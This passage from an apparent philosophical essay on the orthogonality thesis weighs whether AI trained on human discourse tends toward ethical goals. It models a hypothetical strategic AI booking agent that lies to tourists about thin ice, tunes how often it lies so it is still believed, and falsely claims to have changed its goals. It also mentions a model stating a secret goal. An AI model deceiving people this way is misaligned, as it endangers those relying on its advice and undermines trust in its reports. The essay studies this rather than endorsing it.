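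He then argues that the pursuit of coherence would lead an AI system to consider goals beyond its own. Because software can copy itself, the system would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. It would likewise treat its designers as predecessors whose purposes bear on its own, and it would find no sharp line between their purposes and everyone else's. He thinks that fitting all these goals together is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

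The first part is convincing. An agent that tried to find out what Viktor meant would probably not count a drowned regular as a success. But Viktor is content to lie to tourists, so fitting the agent's goal to his wouldn't stop it from lying to them. To rule that out, the agent would have to give the tourists' goals the same weight as Viktor's, which coherence doesn't require. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

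Like Habermas's ideal discussion, Petersen's reasoner takes everyone's aims into account, but it does so alone and could misjudge what the others want. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, since his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. For comparison, five independent claims that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 33 per cent chance of all being true. The argument also doesn't cover goals so simple that an agent has nothing to learn about them.

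### Possible goals and likely goals

The communicative argument doesn't prove that some goals are impossible. It could still be roughly right about what training on human discourse tends to produce, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as if it were a stronger claim, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. This criticism is fair, but it would also be a mistake to infer from a low probability of hostile AI that nobody needs to check for it.

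Armstrong says that developers will probably aim for a narrow range of all possible goals, and that the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't give a system those goals. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though copying or later changes could corrupt them. Training on text is a much looser kind of inheritance, but it seems to have some effect, since small models made bad choices much less often after being trained on text about well-behaved AI systems.

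The goals that training on human writing makes more likely aren't always better ones, since that writing contains salesmen as well as honest advisers. Bostrom chose making paperclips as an example of a goal unconnected to human concerns, yet a Claude model that had to supply a secret goal apparently took this one from its training text.

Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if a true morality moves every intelligent agent. In the middle ground, there is a limited number of resting places, each surrounded by a region from which goals drift toward it. Developers would then need to start a model in the right region. For models trained on discourse, the honest adviser and the charming salesman might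 both be resting places, and nobody has shown which has the larger region around it.

### When many speakers are strategic

Strategic speakers depend on other people's trust, and enough of them can destroy it. Suppose the ice on a lake is thin on 20 days in 100. A tourist gains 1 by fishing on thick ice and loses 9 by falling through thin ice. Without advice she stays at home, because fishing on all 100 days would bring her 80 in gains and 180 in losses. Suppose also that honest agents say "thick" only when it is, while strategic agents say it every day. If a share *s* of the agents are strategic and she follows their advice for 100 days, she can expect 80 in gains and 180*s* in losses. She should listen to the agents only if *s* is below 80/180, or about 44 per cent.

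Above that share, assurances about the ice are useless to everyone, including the liars. But one more liar among a thousand separate agents hardly changes *s*, so the limit applies to the population rather than to any single agent.

The calculation changes if one model runs most of the agents. Suppose that copies of a single strategic model handle 60 per cent of the bookings and the other agents are honest. Tourists who know the figures will stop listening if every copy lies whenever the ice is thin, but they should still believe the copies if they lie on fewer than about 74 per cent of thin-ice days. A model that aimed to maximise its copies' combined bookings would therefore tell the truth on a little over a quarter of those days. This weakly restrains its conduct but leaves its final goal of filling the huts unchanged.

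Honesty would then be a means to many different goals, as staying in operation and gathering resources are. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to pursue those two whatever their final goals. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* argues from Nietzsche that such means are the true end of all intelligence, since nobody can will anything without willing the power to achieve it. But an agent can need something without valuing it for its own sake. Armstrong notes that an AI system skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

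Its partners would know this too, which gives the agent a reason to change its final goal. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It might then adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it has. Viktor, in the cheap-talk game, would likewise have done best if he could have bound himself to tell the truth. A strategic agent could therefore come to adopt something like Habermas's norms, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't exclude this. But it works only if others can inspect the agent's goals directly. If they have to rely on what the agent tells them, it gains just as much by only claiming to have changed.
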